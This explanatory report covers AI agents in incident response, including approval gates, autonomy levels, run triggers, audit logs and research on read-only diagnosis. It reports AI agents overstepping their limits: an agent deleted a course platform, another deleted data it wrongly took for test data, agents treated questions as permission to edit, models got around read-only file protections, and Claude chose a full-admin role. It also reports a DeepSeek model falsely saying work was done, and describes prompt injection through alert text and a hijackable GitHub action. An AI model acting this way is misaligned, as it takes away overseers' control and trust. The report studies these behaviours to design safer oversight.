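Rolling back a shop's payment service is a high-stakes change to production infrastructure, and for such changes Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

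### Approving every change or only the risky ones

Microsoft considers its current rule safe but too blunt, because it treats every write the same way. People who have to approve each meaningful action are still operating the system "one click at a time", but if they approve only the plan, everything after that runs unchecked.

Microsoft's proposed replacement is risk-based approval, in which a guard outside the agent would score each action on the operation, the target and the evidence. The agent could restart a test machine that has clearly stopped responding without asking anyone, but a person would have to approve restarting a critical database or acting on a check that never finished. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and gives no figures on how often the guard is right.

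This approach is attractive mainly because it saves people's attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic's results support that, since the testers who had already answered 50 requests were nearly useless as a safeguard. It also means that a harmless repair at night doesn't have to wait until somebody wakes up.

But the guard needs accurate information about the target and the evidence, and agents have been wrong about both. The agent at PocketOS guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment. If the guard also had the target wrongly labelled as test, it would score the deletion as low risk. An attacker who plants a false cause in the logs can also make a harmful repair look well supported. Requiring a person's approval doesn't remove these dangers, but that person may know things that no monitoring system records, such as a sale that starts at 14:30.

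For an agent whose main job is diagnosis, requiring an engineer to approve every change is the better rule to start with. The agent makes dozens of reads, which need no approval, and proposes perhaps one repair per incident. Because the engineer gets so few requests, approval fatigue is much less of a concern than with coding agents, which ask for permission all day.

Automatic checks are still worth adding, as long as they can only reject requests and not approve them. Fixed rules and a classifier would reject bad requests before the engineer sees them, and she would decide on the rest. In Anthropic's study, this combination let through 110 commands, compared with 910 when testers decided alone. People may also read each request more carefully when they see fewer of them, though the study didn't measure this.

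The agent should give the engineer a repair with several steps as one plan that lists the exact commands. She can then judge the steps together, and the harness can send the plan back to her if the agent proposes changing any of them. Each command should also have fixed limits. In one of Anthropic's internal examples, Claude responded to a request for read-only access to billing data by choosing a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it. An engineer who saw only "grant billing access" in a plan might not have noticed that the role was too broad.

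### Google's autonomy levels

Google treats the amount of approval as something that can change with experience. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy. In the checkout incident, they would work like this:

| Level | What the agent does | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; an ordinary alert reports the errors | Investigates and rolls back |
| L1 | Finds the fault and suggests the rollback | Decides, then runs it herself |
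| L2 | Prepares the rollback and runs it once she agrees | Approves or rejects |
| L3 | Rolls back without asking, if this kind of fault is on an agreed list | Receives a notification |
| L4 | Also tries other repairs if the rollback doesn't work | Sets the limits in advance |

A read-only agent is at L1. Moving it to L2 requires a safe way to carry out repairs and confidence that the agent proposes the right ones. The step from L2 to L3 is the most demanding of the early ones, because people no longer check each action. Google allows L3 only for well-defined situations, so the same agent can be at L3 for a stuck task and at L2 for a payment service.

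The evidence comes from past incidents. Google sorts its incident records into three grades: Bronze records are labeled by software using rough rules, Silver records are labeled by software and checked against better data, and Gold records are verified by human experts. When an engineer marks an incident as repaired, the system suggests what she did, and her accepted or corrected version becomes Gold data. An agent moves up only after a sustained and statistically significant success rate against such data, though Google doesn't publish the rate it requires.

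Microsoft gives customers looser advice. It suggests that they watch the agent's proposals in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous mode. But consistent approval is weak evidence that the proposals were right. Claude Code's users approve 97% of single requests, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous requests. The number of repairs that fixed the fault without causing another would be better evidence.

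Small companies may also have too few incidents to learn much in a month. Suppose an agent proposes $n$ rollbacks and all of them turn out to be right. If the cases are independent, the highest error rate that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

An agent that has made ten correct rollbacks in a row could still have an error rate of up to 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 in a row. Google has run AI Operator on thousands of incidents, but a web shop with ten incidents a month would need two and a half years to reach 300. The shop can add tests on a staging copy or replay old incidents, although neither is quite the same as a live failure. Most shops therefore have a good reason to keep requiring approval for rollbacks.

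When an agent requests permission to act at L3, Google's separate safety system lowers the request to L2 and refers it to an engineer if it finds a raised risk or unusual conditions in production. For example, removing a data centre from service might be routine on a quiet night but dangerous during peak traffic. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agents' actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

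An agent's track record becomes less relevant when its model or the system around it changes. Google therefore tests its agents every night on recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. A shop that lets its agent roll back checkout without approval should require approval again after replacing the model, until the new model has its own track record.

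## The person who starts each run

A gate controls what happens after a diagnosis, but someone also has to decide to investigate in the first place. In the checkout incident, four minutes passed between the alert and the engineer's question. The shop could have saved those minutes by connecting the alert directly to the agent, but then the run would have started without anyone asking for it.

### Ways a run can begin

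AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes three ways to start its agent. A person can type a description of the problem, a ticketing system such as ServiceNow can start a run for each ticket, or another tool can send a webhook, an automatic web message that reports an event. According to GitHub's *Triggers*, GitHub Agentic Workflows can also start on a schedule, when someone opens an issue or a pull request or types a command in a comment, or when another workflow finishes.

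| Trigger | What sets the task | Whose rights can limit the run | What limits the number of runs | Who is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | Her question | Hers | The effort of asking | She is |
| An alert | A threshold and a prompt written earlier | A service identity's | Only a cap, if there is one | Perhaps the engineer on call |
| A schedule | A prompt written earlier | A service identity's | The timetable | Often nobody |
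| A ticket or comment | Whatever its writer typed | The writer's, if the harness can identify them | How often people write | Usually the writer |
| A message from another system | Text that the system put together | A service identity's | Only a cap, if there is one | Depends on the sender |

The engineer who starts a run narrows the task by asking a specific question. "Why is checkout failing?" points the agent to checkout rather than the catalogue, and the agent can stop once it has an answer. On AWS's form for manual starts, the engineer also enters when the incident happened and can give a starting point, such as an alarm or a log excerpt. When an alert starts the run, it supplies little more than a service and a number, so someone has to write the question in advance, without knowing what will go wrong.

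The access rights of the person who starts a run can also limit what the agent may read for them, but only if the harness applies those rights, which Microsoft's Azure agent doesn't do by default.

People start few runs because asking takes effort. An alert that fires every ten minutes from midnight to eight could start 48 runs and might cost $240 at the example ceiling of $5 each. AWS reduces this repetition by comparing each new incident with active investigations, typically those from the last 20 minutes. A model then links the incident to one of them or starts a new run. The model can mistakenly link unrelated faults, which an engineer then has to separate.

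An engineer waiting for an answer will probably read it while it is still useful, and she will notice if it never arrives. A report scheduled for three in the morning may go unread for days.

An engineer can start a run without reviewing it. She sees her question and the report, but perhaps none of the calls the agent made in between. Grigorev was watching when an agent he had started deleted his course platform.

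### Questions that agents take as permission

An agent can make a change even when the person who started the run only asked a clear question. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. They counted an episode of misalignment only when the developer visibly objected to or corrected something the agent had done. A language model found the candidates, and a second pass discarded almost half of them, leaving 16,118 episodes. In 10.2% of these, the agent had gone beyond the request on its own initiative.

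That percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions, and comes to about 1,644 episodes. One session can contain several, so at most 8% of sessions had a recorded case. The real figure could be higher, because developers sometimes undo unwanted work without commenting on it. The study also has no count of the questions developers asked, so it can't show how likely a question is to trigger a change.

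Tang and colleagues describe two patterns in these cases. Some agents treated a question as permission to edit, and others went beyond a narrow task. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two. In one example of the first pattern, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the document's format. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be landscape.

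This kind of overreach fell as a share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all kinds became rarer per message. Violations of explicit instructions were the largest category, at 38.3%, and their share grew. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but these developers were correcting their agents as they worked, which nobody does during an overnight run.

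Lim and Neo (2026) tested the first pattern separately in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model play the user from there, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 did more than read in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one continuation, the simulated user asked how feasible an idea was, and DeepSeek replied that it was feasible and already implemented.

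A diagnostic agent's rates would probably be lower than these. In all 100 sessions, an agent had written all of the code, so the history was full of edits the user had wanted, whereas a diagnostic run starts without that history. The fivefold difference between models is still a good reason to repeat such a test before switching to a new model.

Clear wording helps. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent needed to edit a file that was marked read-only, and the three models got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 continuations. A written project rule against doing so cut this to zero for two models and to 13 for Kimi K3. Qu and colleagues likewise found that stating the limits reduced violations without always eliminating them. A request for the checkout run could therefore read:

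> Explain why checkout has returned errors since 14:05. Read only checkout's metrics, logs, deployment history, database connections and source code. Do not restart, edit or deploy anything. Report the likely cause, the evidence and anything you could not check. If you recommend a repair, describe it and stop.

The run's permissions shouldn't depend on how the model interprets a sentence. "Can you restart checkout?" could be an order or a question about the agent's abilities. If every diagnostic run starts without write permission and the model mistakes the question for an order, the restart call is refused. An engineer who wants the restart makes a separate request, which goes through the gate.

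### Checks on who may start a run

GitHub checks the role of whoever triggers a run and cancels the run if the check fails. By default, only people with admin, maintainer or write permission pass, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. GitHub skips the check for schedules and for runs that follow another workflow, which it classes as safe triggers. A workflow's author can let anyone trigger it by setting `roles: all`, which GitHub calls high risk in public repositories.

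GitHub also blocks pull requests from forks. A fork is a separate copy of a repository, and anyone can fork a public project and propose changes from the copy. The workflow's author can allow particular forks. GitHub identifies them by repository ID, so an attacker cannot bypass the block by renaming a fork.

The role check doesn't cover whoever wrote the text in the prompt. In GitLost, the run began when an issue written by a stranger was assigned. Microsoft (2026) describes a general pattern in which an event in a repository starts the run and text from outsiders enters the prompt with it.

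An exception to a role check can also let outsiders start a run. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs the company's coding agent in response to events in a repository. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* explains that the action required write access but exempted automated accounts, on the assumption that an administrator had installed them. Outsiders could qualify for the exemption, so a stranger could start the agent by opening an issue and also write the text it would read. When GMO Flatt Security found the flaw, only one of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person.

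The agent could write to the repository by default, so an attacker might have changed the project's code. The action's own repository, from which other projects download it, was also exposed. The Hacker News (2026) also reports that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start it, although the company's documentation already described that setting as risky. Many projects copied the example. These reports describe a researcher's findings, not a known attack. With a read-only agent, the same flaw could still have leaked data and run up costs.

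#### Azure's roles and AWS's permissions

Microsoft's engineers describe four roles for people who share an agent: readers watch, users chat, operators manage shared settings, and administrators approve actions. The roles are different in the product's current documentation. A Standard User can chat and create scheduled tasks. An Author writes incident response plans but can't chat, schedule tasks or approve actions.

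This division may leave a gap, because Microsoft's scheduled tasks run in Autonomous mode by default. A Standard User can't approve a restart but could apparently schedule a task that performs one, if the agent's identity has write permission. A customer can test this on a staging system, or avoid the problem by giving the agent's identity only read permission.

Customers also shouldn't rely on their memory of the defaults, which have changed. In an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, incident plans asked before acting by default, and there was a global limit on autonomy.

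AWS has separate permissions for starting an investigation and approving a repair plan, but the sample operator policy in *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* grants both to the same person. A team that wants a second person to approve repairs has to remove `aidevops:UpdateBacklogTask` from whoever starts the runs. That permission also covers cancelling an investigation, so the person who starts a run could no longer cancel it.

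### What a webhook's signature proves

AWS can't check a person's role when another system starts the run, so it checks a secret instead. For a general-purpose webhook, the sender and AWS share a key $k$. The sample code in AWS's *Invoking DevOps Agent through Webhook* computes a signature $s$ from that key, the time $t$ and the message $m$:

$$s = \text{HMAC-SHA256}(k,\; t \,\Vert\, \text{“:”} \,\Vert\, m)$$

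The symbol $\Vert$ means that the sender joins the pieces into one string. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Someone without the key can't forge a message or alter one on the way.

The signature doesn't show that the content is safe. AWS's template for Grafana, a monitoring tool, copies an alert's labels and annotations into the message. Suppose the shop's alert includes the latest error line from checkout, which contains a sentence typed by a visitor. The sender signs that sentence with everything else, and AWS accepts it. The sentence then reaches the agent in the incident's description, where the model may give it more weight than a line in a log.

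The shop can prevent this by sending only fixed values, such as the alert's name, the service and the time, and having the harness insert them into a question that an engineer wrote in advance.

Datadog, ServiceNow, Slack and some other services use a bearer token with AWS. This is a secret string that the sender attaches to each message. The token doesn't depend on the message's content, so anyone who steals it can send any message.

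### Arguments for and against automatic starts

An automatic run can catch evidence before it disappears. If a colleague had restarted checkout at 14:07 out of habit, the 50 idle connections would have been gone by the time the engineer asked her question. A run that began at 14:05 would already have listed them. Network faults also often come and go. In an example from AWS, an alarm on network timeouts triggers the agent to start investigating before anyone notices the problem.

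Automatic starts save the most time at night, when an engineer would otherwise have to wake up and log in before she could ask the agent anything. Microsoft says its agent has saved its own product teams more than 20,000 engineering hours, but that figure covers every use of the agent, so it doesn't show how much time automatic starts saved.

Costs grow with the number of runs. Microsoft charges for active work on top of a standing fee. AWS sets a monthly limit, and once a customer reaches it, AWS cancels new investigations as soon as they start. A few weeks of false alarms could leave the shop without its agent during a real outage. Frequent runs can also take up too much of people's time. According to GitHub's *Example*, maintainers who found the default schedule too frequent ran the automation less often instead of switching it off.

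Automatic starts also weaken accountability, because nobody decides at the time that the run is worthwhile. Strangers may also be able to trigger a run, as the attackers did in the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues.

Caps can replace some of the restraint that people provide. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives an example of five runs per user per hour, and GitHub stops an agent after 20 minutes by default. GitHub also limits each agent to starting one further run by default, because if every agent could start three more, the fifth generation would have 3⁵ = 243 agents. People with write access are exempt from the hourly cap unless the workflow's author changes this, so a colleague's faulty script could still start hundreds of runs.

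#### Automatic reading, human decisions

A compromise is to start read-only runs automatically and require a person for anything more. Microsoft describes a set-up like this, in which the agent has at most the Reader role and leaves its evidence, queries and timestamps for an engineer to act on. In the checkout incident, the alert would start the five reads at 14:05. At 14:09 the engineer would find the report, ask any further questions under her own authority, and send the rollback through the gate.

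This is the best default for most shops because it keeps nearly all the benefit of an automatic start and leaves the risky decision to a person. Reading can still cause harm, such as slow queries and leaked data, so an automatic run should have narrower permissions than one a person starts. No user's rights limit an automatic run, so it shouldn't read customers' orders at all. For an expensive investigation, GitHub lets an event prepare the run and a person approve its start.

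### Recording who asked

After an incident, the shop may need to know why an agent queried the order database at 14:11 and on whose behalf. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records each request to the agent, including who made it, when and from which IP address. AWS also keeps a journal of the agent's steps, which the agent can't edit afterwards. Microsoft says Azure's log for an incident includes the system that reported it, the response plan that handled it and whether the agent acted alone or waited for review. If an administrator lends the agent her permissions, the result includes her name.

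Such logs are easy to misread. SecureAuth's *Investigate agent activity* warns that its tool-call records always list the agent as the actor. The person whose access the agent used is in another field, so a report built on the actor field would attribute every call to the agent alone. Microsoft's identity logs have separate fields for whoever initiated an event and whoever performed it.

Records can also fail to link an action to the person who started the run when an agent works across two clouds. Microsoft notes that when Azure SRE Agent investigates a system on AWS, its session name there identifies the agent but not the investigation. If two engineers ask questions at the same time, AWS's log alone won't show which of them caused a particular query. A harness can solve this by giving each run a number and attaching it to every session and tool call.

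The table shows what the shop might record for a run that the engineer starts and for one that the alert starts.

| Entry | The engineer's question | The alert |
|---|---|---|
| Started by | Her account, at 14:09 | The rule "checkout errors", at 14:05 |
| Person responsible | The engineer | Whoever last approved the rule |
| Request | Her exact words | The alert's values and the version of the prompt |
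| Authority | What both she and the agent may read | The alert's service identity |
| Changes | The rollback and who approved it | None possible |

For the second row, the shop has to keep a history of who changed each alert rule and assign every rule a current owner, because a rule may be years old and its author may have left. The owner should also receive the bill for the runs the rule starts.

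## How well agents diagnose with read-only access

In the most detailed account from a working company, the agent got stuck mainly where it couldn't read enough, and permission to change production systems would have helped little.

### Eight database incidents in ten days

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) examines Claude Code's work on eight database incidents at a large technology company that asked to stay anonymous. The company's system sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and email. Pinto worked there, directed the agent, and later reconstructed the incidents from session transcripts, code changes and deployment records.

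In the development environment, the agent could do everything a developer can. In production it had three narrow views:

- It could search application logs, except for an indexed set behind a browser login.
- It could inspect the Kubernetes cluster, but not run commands in the database or restart anything.
- It could write database queries, but a person had to run them through a read-only proxy. It wrote 28, of which 25 concerned a single incident.

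The agent also wrote the repairs, but a second developer had to approve each one before it was merged, so in production the agent worked much like a read-only agent with a gate.

Five of the incidents involved concurrency faults, which appeared only when several processes used the database at once. In all five, the agent first proposed a cause or repair that it later withdrew. In the other three incidents, two of the first repairs held and one only stopped the symptom.

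| Incident | Concurrent | Repair commits | Deployments | What the agent couldn't see | Its reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory ran out | No | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| A summary blocked by a lock | Yes | 3 | 3 | Live locks | – |
| A lock that wasn't released | Yes | 6 | 3 | Live locks | The code contradicted its first guess |
| Messages queued too early | No | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| A campaign missing from a screen | No | 1 | 1 | – | – |
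| Slow sending | Yes | 0 | 0 | Live throughput | It overlooked a limit in the settings |
| Rows deleted during an update | Yes | 5 | 2 | Which environment it was in | It fixed on an old problem |
| A faulty retry after a deadlock | Yes | 3 | 1 | The full deadlock report | It misread what a rollback undoes |

An agent can learn from source code which collisions between processes are possible, but only the running system shows which one happened. Locks may be gone before anyone looks, and a developer's machine doesn't reproduce the production load. The agent's guesses in the eight incidents were reasonable but wrong, and Pinto found none that contradicted what the agent had already seen.

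The team made nine deployments for the five concurrent incidents. Four of these incidents needed at least one deployment each, so at most five of the nine were false starts. The delivery pipeline takes about 12 minutes, so the false starts directly added at most an hour, plus the time to review each repair and watch whether it worked. Pinto writes in the abstract that each wrong guess led to a deployment, but in the slow-sending incident measurements refuted six guesses, and Pinto counts no deployments for it. The final repair for that incident was a change to one setting.

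### A program that blocked itself

The summary incident is the only one that Pinto attributes to missing access alone. A database *lock* keeps other transactions from changing a row until the transaction that holds it finishes. The incident went roughly like this:

1. The sending program changed a row, and the database locked the row until the program's transaction ended.
2. Before ending it, the program opened a second database session to save a summary. That session needed the same row, so it waited for the first until it timed out.
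3. The agent saw the timeouts in the logs but not which session held the lock. It guessed that saving the status earlier would release the lock, and the team deployed that repair. The logs then showed 12 more failures in six minutes.
4. To see the locks, the agent wrote a small probe that read PostgreSQL's list of current locks, and the team had to ship the probe to production.
5. A third commit stopped the program from holding the row while it saved the summary, and the failures ended.

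An engineer could have queried the locks for the agent, but the lock might have gone before she ran the query. The missing read permission therefore led to an extra change in production, which a read-only design is supposed to avoid.

### Missing access or faulty reasoning

Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did, but the count is close, with access gaps in five incidents and reasoning errors in four. Some of the incidents could also have been classified the other way. In the slow-sending incident, the limit that caused the problem was in a settings file the agent could read. When rows disappeared during an update, the agent began by investigating a test environment, which Pinto counts as missing information about which environment it was in, though others might call it carelessness.

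The deadlock is a better example of how the two problems combine. In a deadlock, two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. The application's log truncated the database's report, so the agent couldn't tell which transactions were involved. It couldn't remove the cause, so it made the program retry, which wiped out unsaved work. Better access might have made the retry unnecessary, but the database library's documentation already explained what a rollback does.

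These findings come from one author's reading of one system over ten days, and that author had also directed the agent. No second person checked the classifications, and the company's data is confidential. About 79% of the model calls went to a DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus. A stronger model might have avoided some errors, but Pinto didn't record which model made which guess. The study had no control group. An AI agent had also written the first version of the software, which may have left more concurrency faults than usual.

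Even so, none of the five access gaps was a missing permission to change data. The agent lacked a list of locks, a complete error report, live measurements and a clear label for its environment, all of which a company can supply to a read-only agent.

### Three ways to let the agent see more

Pinto proposes three tools but hasn't built them.

A safe query interface would let the agent look up current locks, running queries, query plans and the state of particular rows. It would sit behind the company's existing login controls and record every request. The interface can't change production if it offers only fixed read operations and uses a database account without write permission. In the summary incident, the agent could have looked up which session held the lock without waiting for a colleague or deploying a probe. Row contents need more care than lock lists because in this system they could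 include customers' phone numbers.

A recorder would continuously save lock waits and complete deadlock reports to its own store. The agent would have read-only access to that store and could search it after a lock had gone. At this company, the database server's log already recorded the full deadlock reports, but the agent could read only the application's shortened copy. Access to the server log might have been enough for that incident.

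A replay environment would run captured production traffic against a separate copy of the system. The agent could try repairs there, including harmful ones, without touching the original. Of the three, this takes the most work to build. The copy has to imitate outside services, since a replay connected to the real WhatsApp service would message customers again. The replay may also fail to reproduce a collision that depends on exact timing.

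### Experiments that hide part of the evidence

Pinto couldn't test what would have happened with more access. Researchers using recorded incidents can test the effect of less access by hiding some of the data. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) did this as part of a study of 48,000 simulated runs. The study tested six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, on 300 faults from two web applications.

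Withholding metrics typically reduced the models' accuracy in locating a fault by 7 to 15 percentage points, and withholding logs reduced their accuracy in naming its type by up to 13 points. But withholding traces often improved the overall diagnosis, by at most six or seven points, because the many trace alerts had obscured rarer, more useful signals. These models were weak by late 2026 standards, so newer ones may handle traces better. The best result for naming both the location and type of a fault within three guesses was 36% on one data set and 9% on the other.

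*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that removing traces cut its agent's accuracy on a telecom company's system by 45.1 percentage points, from 62.7% to 17.6%. Faulty machines in that system often showed little change in their own metrics and could be noticed only because the programs running on them were slow. Removing traces lowered accuracy by less than four points on a bank's system and less than one on an online marketplace.

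A team can't tell from general studies which data its agent can do without. Before it removes the agent's permission to read a source, the team can replay some of its own past incidents with only that source hidden.

### Free choice of what to read

A harness can also limit an investigation by fixing its steps in advance. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three simple harnesses with five published diagnostic agents built around such steps. The first harness gave the model a prepared package of evidence in a single call. The second let it write database queries. The third was OpenAI's Codex, which worked in a folder of recorded telemetry that it could analyse but was told not to modify.

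The test contained 90 incidents from eight public data sets. The table shows how often each method named the true root-cause component first, averaged over two or three mid-priced models.

| Method | Correct first answer |
|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2% |
| Model writing database queries | 72.8% |
| One call with prepared evidence | 65.3% |
| Published diagnostic agents | 15.6% to 53.3% |
| Best statistical method | 38.9% |
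| Random guess | 5.5% |

The best single run reached 88.9%. It used Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort, cost about 26 cents per incident and took under five minutes.

In one incident, a misconfiguration meant that calls to the inventory service reached no running program. The service raised no errors because it no longer received any requests. The only obvious sign was in the logs of another service, cart, where refused connections rose from 43 to 609. Codex found this in seven commands. One of the published agents, FoA, followed a fixed procedure that never read the logs, and it blamed cart. Another, mABC, traced only the calls that arrived at each service, so it also stopped at cart.

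The comparison doesn't prove that fixed steps cause the lower scores, because the agents that use them were designed for weaker models, and Bi and colleagues had to rebuild three of the five agents from their papers. Scores also varied between runs. With the cheapest model, Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% on the same 90 incidents, so a team that tests its agent once on ten old incidents will learn little.

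EviRCA's results seem to suggest the opposite. Ordinary code first condenses the telemetry into short descriptions of anomalies. The model examines these through a few read-only tools, but can't run code or read the raw data. On OpenRCA, a set of 335 failures from three companies' systems, EviRCA got every requested detail right in up to 43.9% of cases, compared with at most 15.2% for older methods. But those older methods included RCA-Agent, which also did worse than the simple harnesses in the study by Bi and colleagues. That study left EviRCA out because it needs a hand-written description of each system, so nobody has compared EviRCA with the simple harnesses on the same incidents.

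The model in EviRCA still chooses which tool to call next. An allowlist of read operations therefore doesn't have to make a diagnosis worse, as long as it allows access to the necessary evidence and the model can decide the order of the investigation.

### Right answers with incomplete explanations

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined how agents reach their answers. They ran nine agent designs with the model Qwen 3.5 Plus on 500 simulated faults in a train-ticket application, and repeated one design with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 investigations. With Qwen, the three best designs, including Claude Code, named the right service in 78% to 80% of cases, and the five built specifically for diagnosis did so in 43% to 53%. The design tested with both models named the right service in 79.2% of cases with Qwen and 90.0% with Claude Sonnet.

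Lu and colleagues also checked whether the agents understood how each fault had spread. They compared the links $E$ that an agent reported between services with the true links $E^*$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|E \cap E^*|}{|E| + |E^*|}$$

Suppose a database fault slows checkout, and checkout then slows the shop's web page. An agent reports that the database slowed both directly. It names the right root cause, but only one of its two links is correct, so it scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. An engineer who relied on the false link might look for a nonexistent direct connection between the database and the web page. Even among correct diagnoses, no agent design averaged more than 0.67.

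Agents reached wrong diagnoses because they never looked at the decisive evidence, misread it, or held on to an early idea. In 68% of Qwen's 104 failed runs, the agent never tested the link it claimed between services, and in 52% it never compared the incident with normal operation. Claude Sonnet looked further but misread what it found in 86% of its 50 failures. Failed runs were also longer on average, so a long search often ends in a wrong diagnosis.

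Riddell and colleagues similarly found that a model was at least 45% less likely to reach a correct answer when it fixed on one explanation too early. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that OpenRCA's own agent often left files unread and chose the first anomaly it found.

### Scores in late 2026 and what they leave out

The top scores in these and other tests vary widely, partly because each test asks for something different.

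Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* tests whether agents can find everything responsible for a failure in a saved copy of a Kubernetes system. In May 2026, every frontier model scored below 50%, according to Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), and by late November the highest score had reached 56.2%. Agents scored 11.4% in 2025 on the original version, Jha et al.'s *ITBench*, but it used a different measure, so the results aren't directly comparable.

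*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the agent must repair a running application without damaging anything else. The agent reads metrics and logs through a read-only tool and has narrow permissions for the repair.

| Test | What the agent must do | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 500 faults | Name the faulty service | 90.0% |
| Bi and colleagues, 90 incidents | Name the faulty component first | 88.9% |
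| Incident-Arena, 20 tasks | Repair a live system safely | 64.3% |
| ITBench-AA | Name every responsible component and few others | 56.2% |
| EviRCA on OpenRCA, 335 failures | Get every requested detail right, such as time, component and reason | 43.9% |

Accuracy will probably be lower than in the top rows when evidence is missing. Bi and colleagues screened 542 recorded incidents and excluded 194 of them (36%), most often because there was already trouble before the fault (69 incidents) or because the data contained no detectable evidence of the fault (56). The exclusions make the test fairer, but an engineer on call can't exclude an incident because its evidence is missing. The test also gives each agent the time of the failure and a list of possible causes, and almost every incident has a single cause.

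Pinto argues that benchmarks measure how well an agent searches plentiful evidence, whereas production systems may not have recorded the evidence. A few newer tests vary what the agent can see. *APTInvestBench* (2026) presents the same security incident under seven conditions, including missing and deleted logs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) removes one kind of signal at a time, though it covers failures of AI agents rather than web services.

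Diagnosis can also be harder in a benchmark than in a company. The incidents used by Bi and colleagues include telemetry but no source code or deployment history. In the checkout run, those two sources showed the new version and the line it skipped.

### When a person acts on a wrong diagnosis

The damage from a wrong diagnosis depends on the repair it leads to. A needless rollback may waste a few minutes, while new code can add a second fault, as the retry did in Pinto's deadlock incident.

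Tobias Schmidt tested AWS's agent in *AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it*, an article in the newsletter AWS for the Real World. In one test, a program tried to update a database table whose name ended in `-v1`, but its permission covered a table without that ending. The agent correctly found the program's setting, the permission and the commit behind them, then recommended changing the permission to match the program. But the table ending in `-v1` didn't exist, so following the advice would have replaced an "access denied" error with a "not found" error. This was one small test, but it shows that accurate evidence can make a wrong conclusion convincing. Listing the existing tables would have exposed the mistake without changing anything.

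A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a valid repair either. Fu and colleagues cite a study, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair.

### A report that an engineer can check

The engineer on call needs to be able to find such a mistake within a minute or two. For the checkout incident, the agent's report could look like this:

| Part | Content |
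|---|---|
| Likely cause | Version 212 keeps a database connection each time a customer cancels a payment |
| Evidence | Only checkout has failed since 14:05 (metrics). All 50 connections are in use, nearly all idle (database, 14:11). Version 212 skips the line that returns the connection (source code) |
| Inferred, not observed | Cancelled payments used up the connections between 13:58 and 14:05 |
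| Rejected alternatives | Payment company down: calls to it succeed. Surge in traffic: the connections would be busy |
| Not seen | Firewall changes: access denied |
| Test that would refute this | Count the payments cancelled between 13:58 and 14:05. If there are far fewer than the idle connections, something else is holding them |

The refuting test is the most useful part because it can distinguish the agent's explanation from the one it couldn't check, that a firewall silently cut the connections, which can also leave them looking idle to the database. If the logs show 48 cancelled payments and the database shows 48 idle connections, the agent is very probably right. If customers cancelled only six payments, the line is still faulty but doesn't explain the outage. The engineer might still try the rollback because it's quick, but she would keep looking for another cause.

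The harness should fill in the evidence from its own record of the run, with a link to each query and the time it ran. Riddell and colleagues list invented evidence among the failures they found, and this keeps the model from citing a query that never ran. The harness can also reject a proposed cause that began after its supposed effect.

Separating observations from inferences helps the person investigating decide where to look first. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a heavy-vehicle diagnostic system that labels a link between events as inferred if an agent added it later. One agent that searches for harmful code changes reports nothing unless it finds evidence of one.

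The list of alternatives shouldn't have a fixed length. Riddell and colleagues required three explanations for every fault and noticed that models often added weak ones to fill the list. The agent should instead record each explanation it actually considered and the result that ruled it out. Pinto's team kept such a list between sessions so that the agent wouldn't return to ideas it had already disproved, and Pinto considers this the proposed improvement that needs the fewest resources.

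Making the agent check its work can also improve the diagnosis. Lu and colleagues gave the agent an overview of the available data before its first query, and added instructions to look for commonly missed evidence at the start and to compare the conclusion with the findings at the end. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and data set they tried. In the most carefully repeated test, with 400 incidents and five runs, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, and the cost per incident rose from 9 to 16 cents. The agents misread evidence about as often as before, so an engineer should open at least the result that the diagnosis most depends on.
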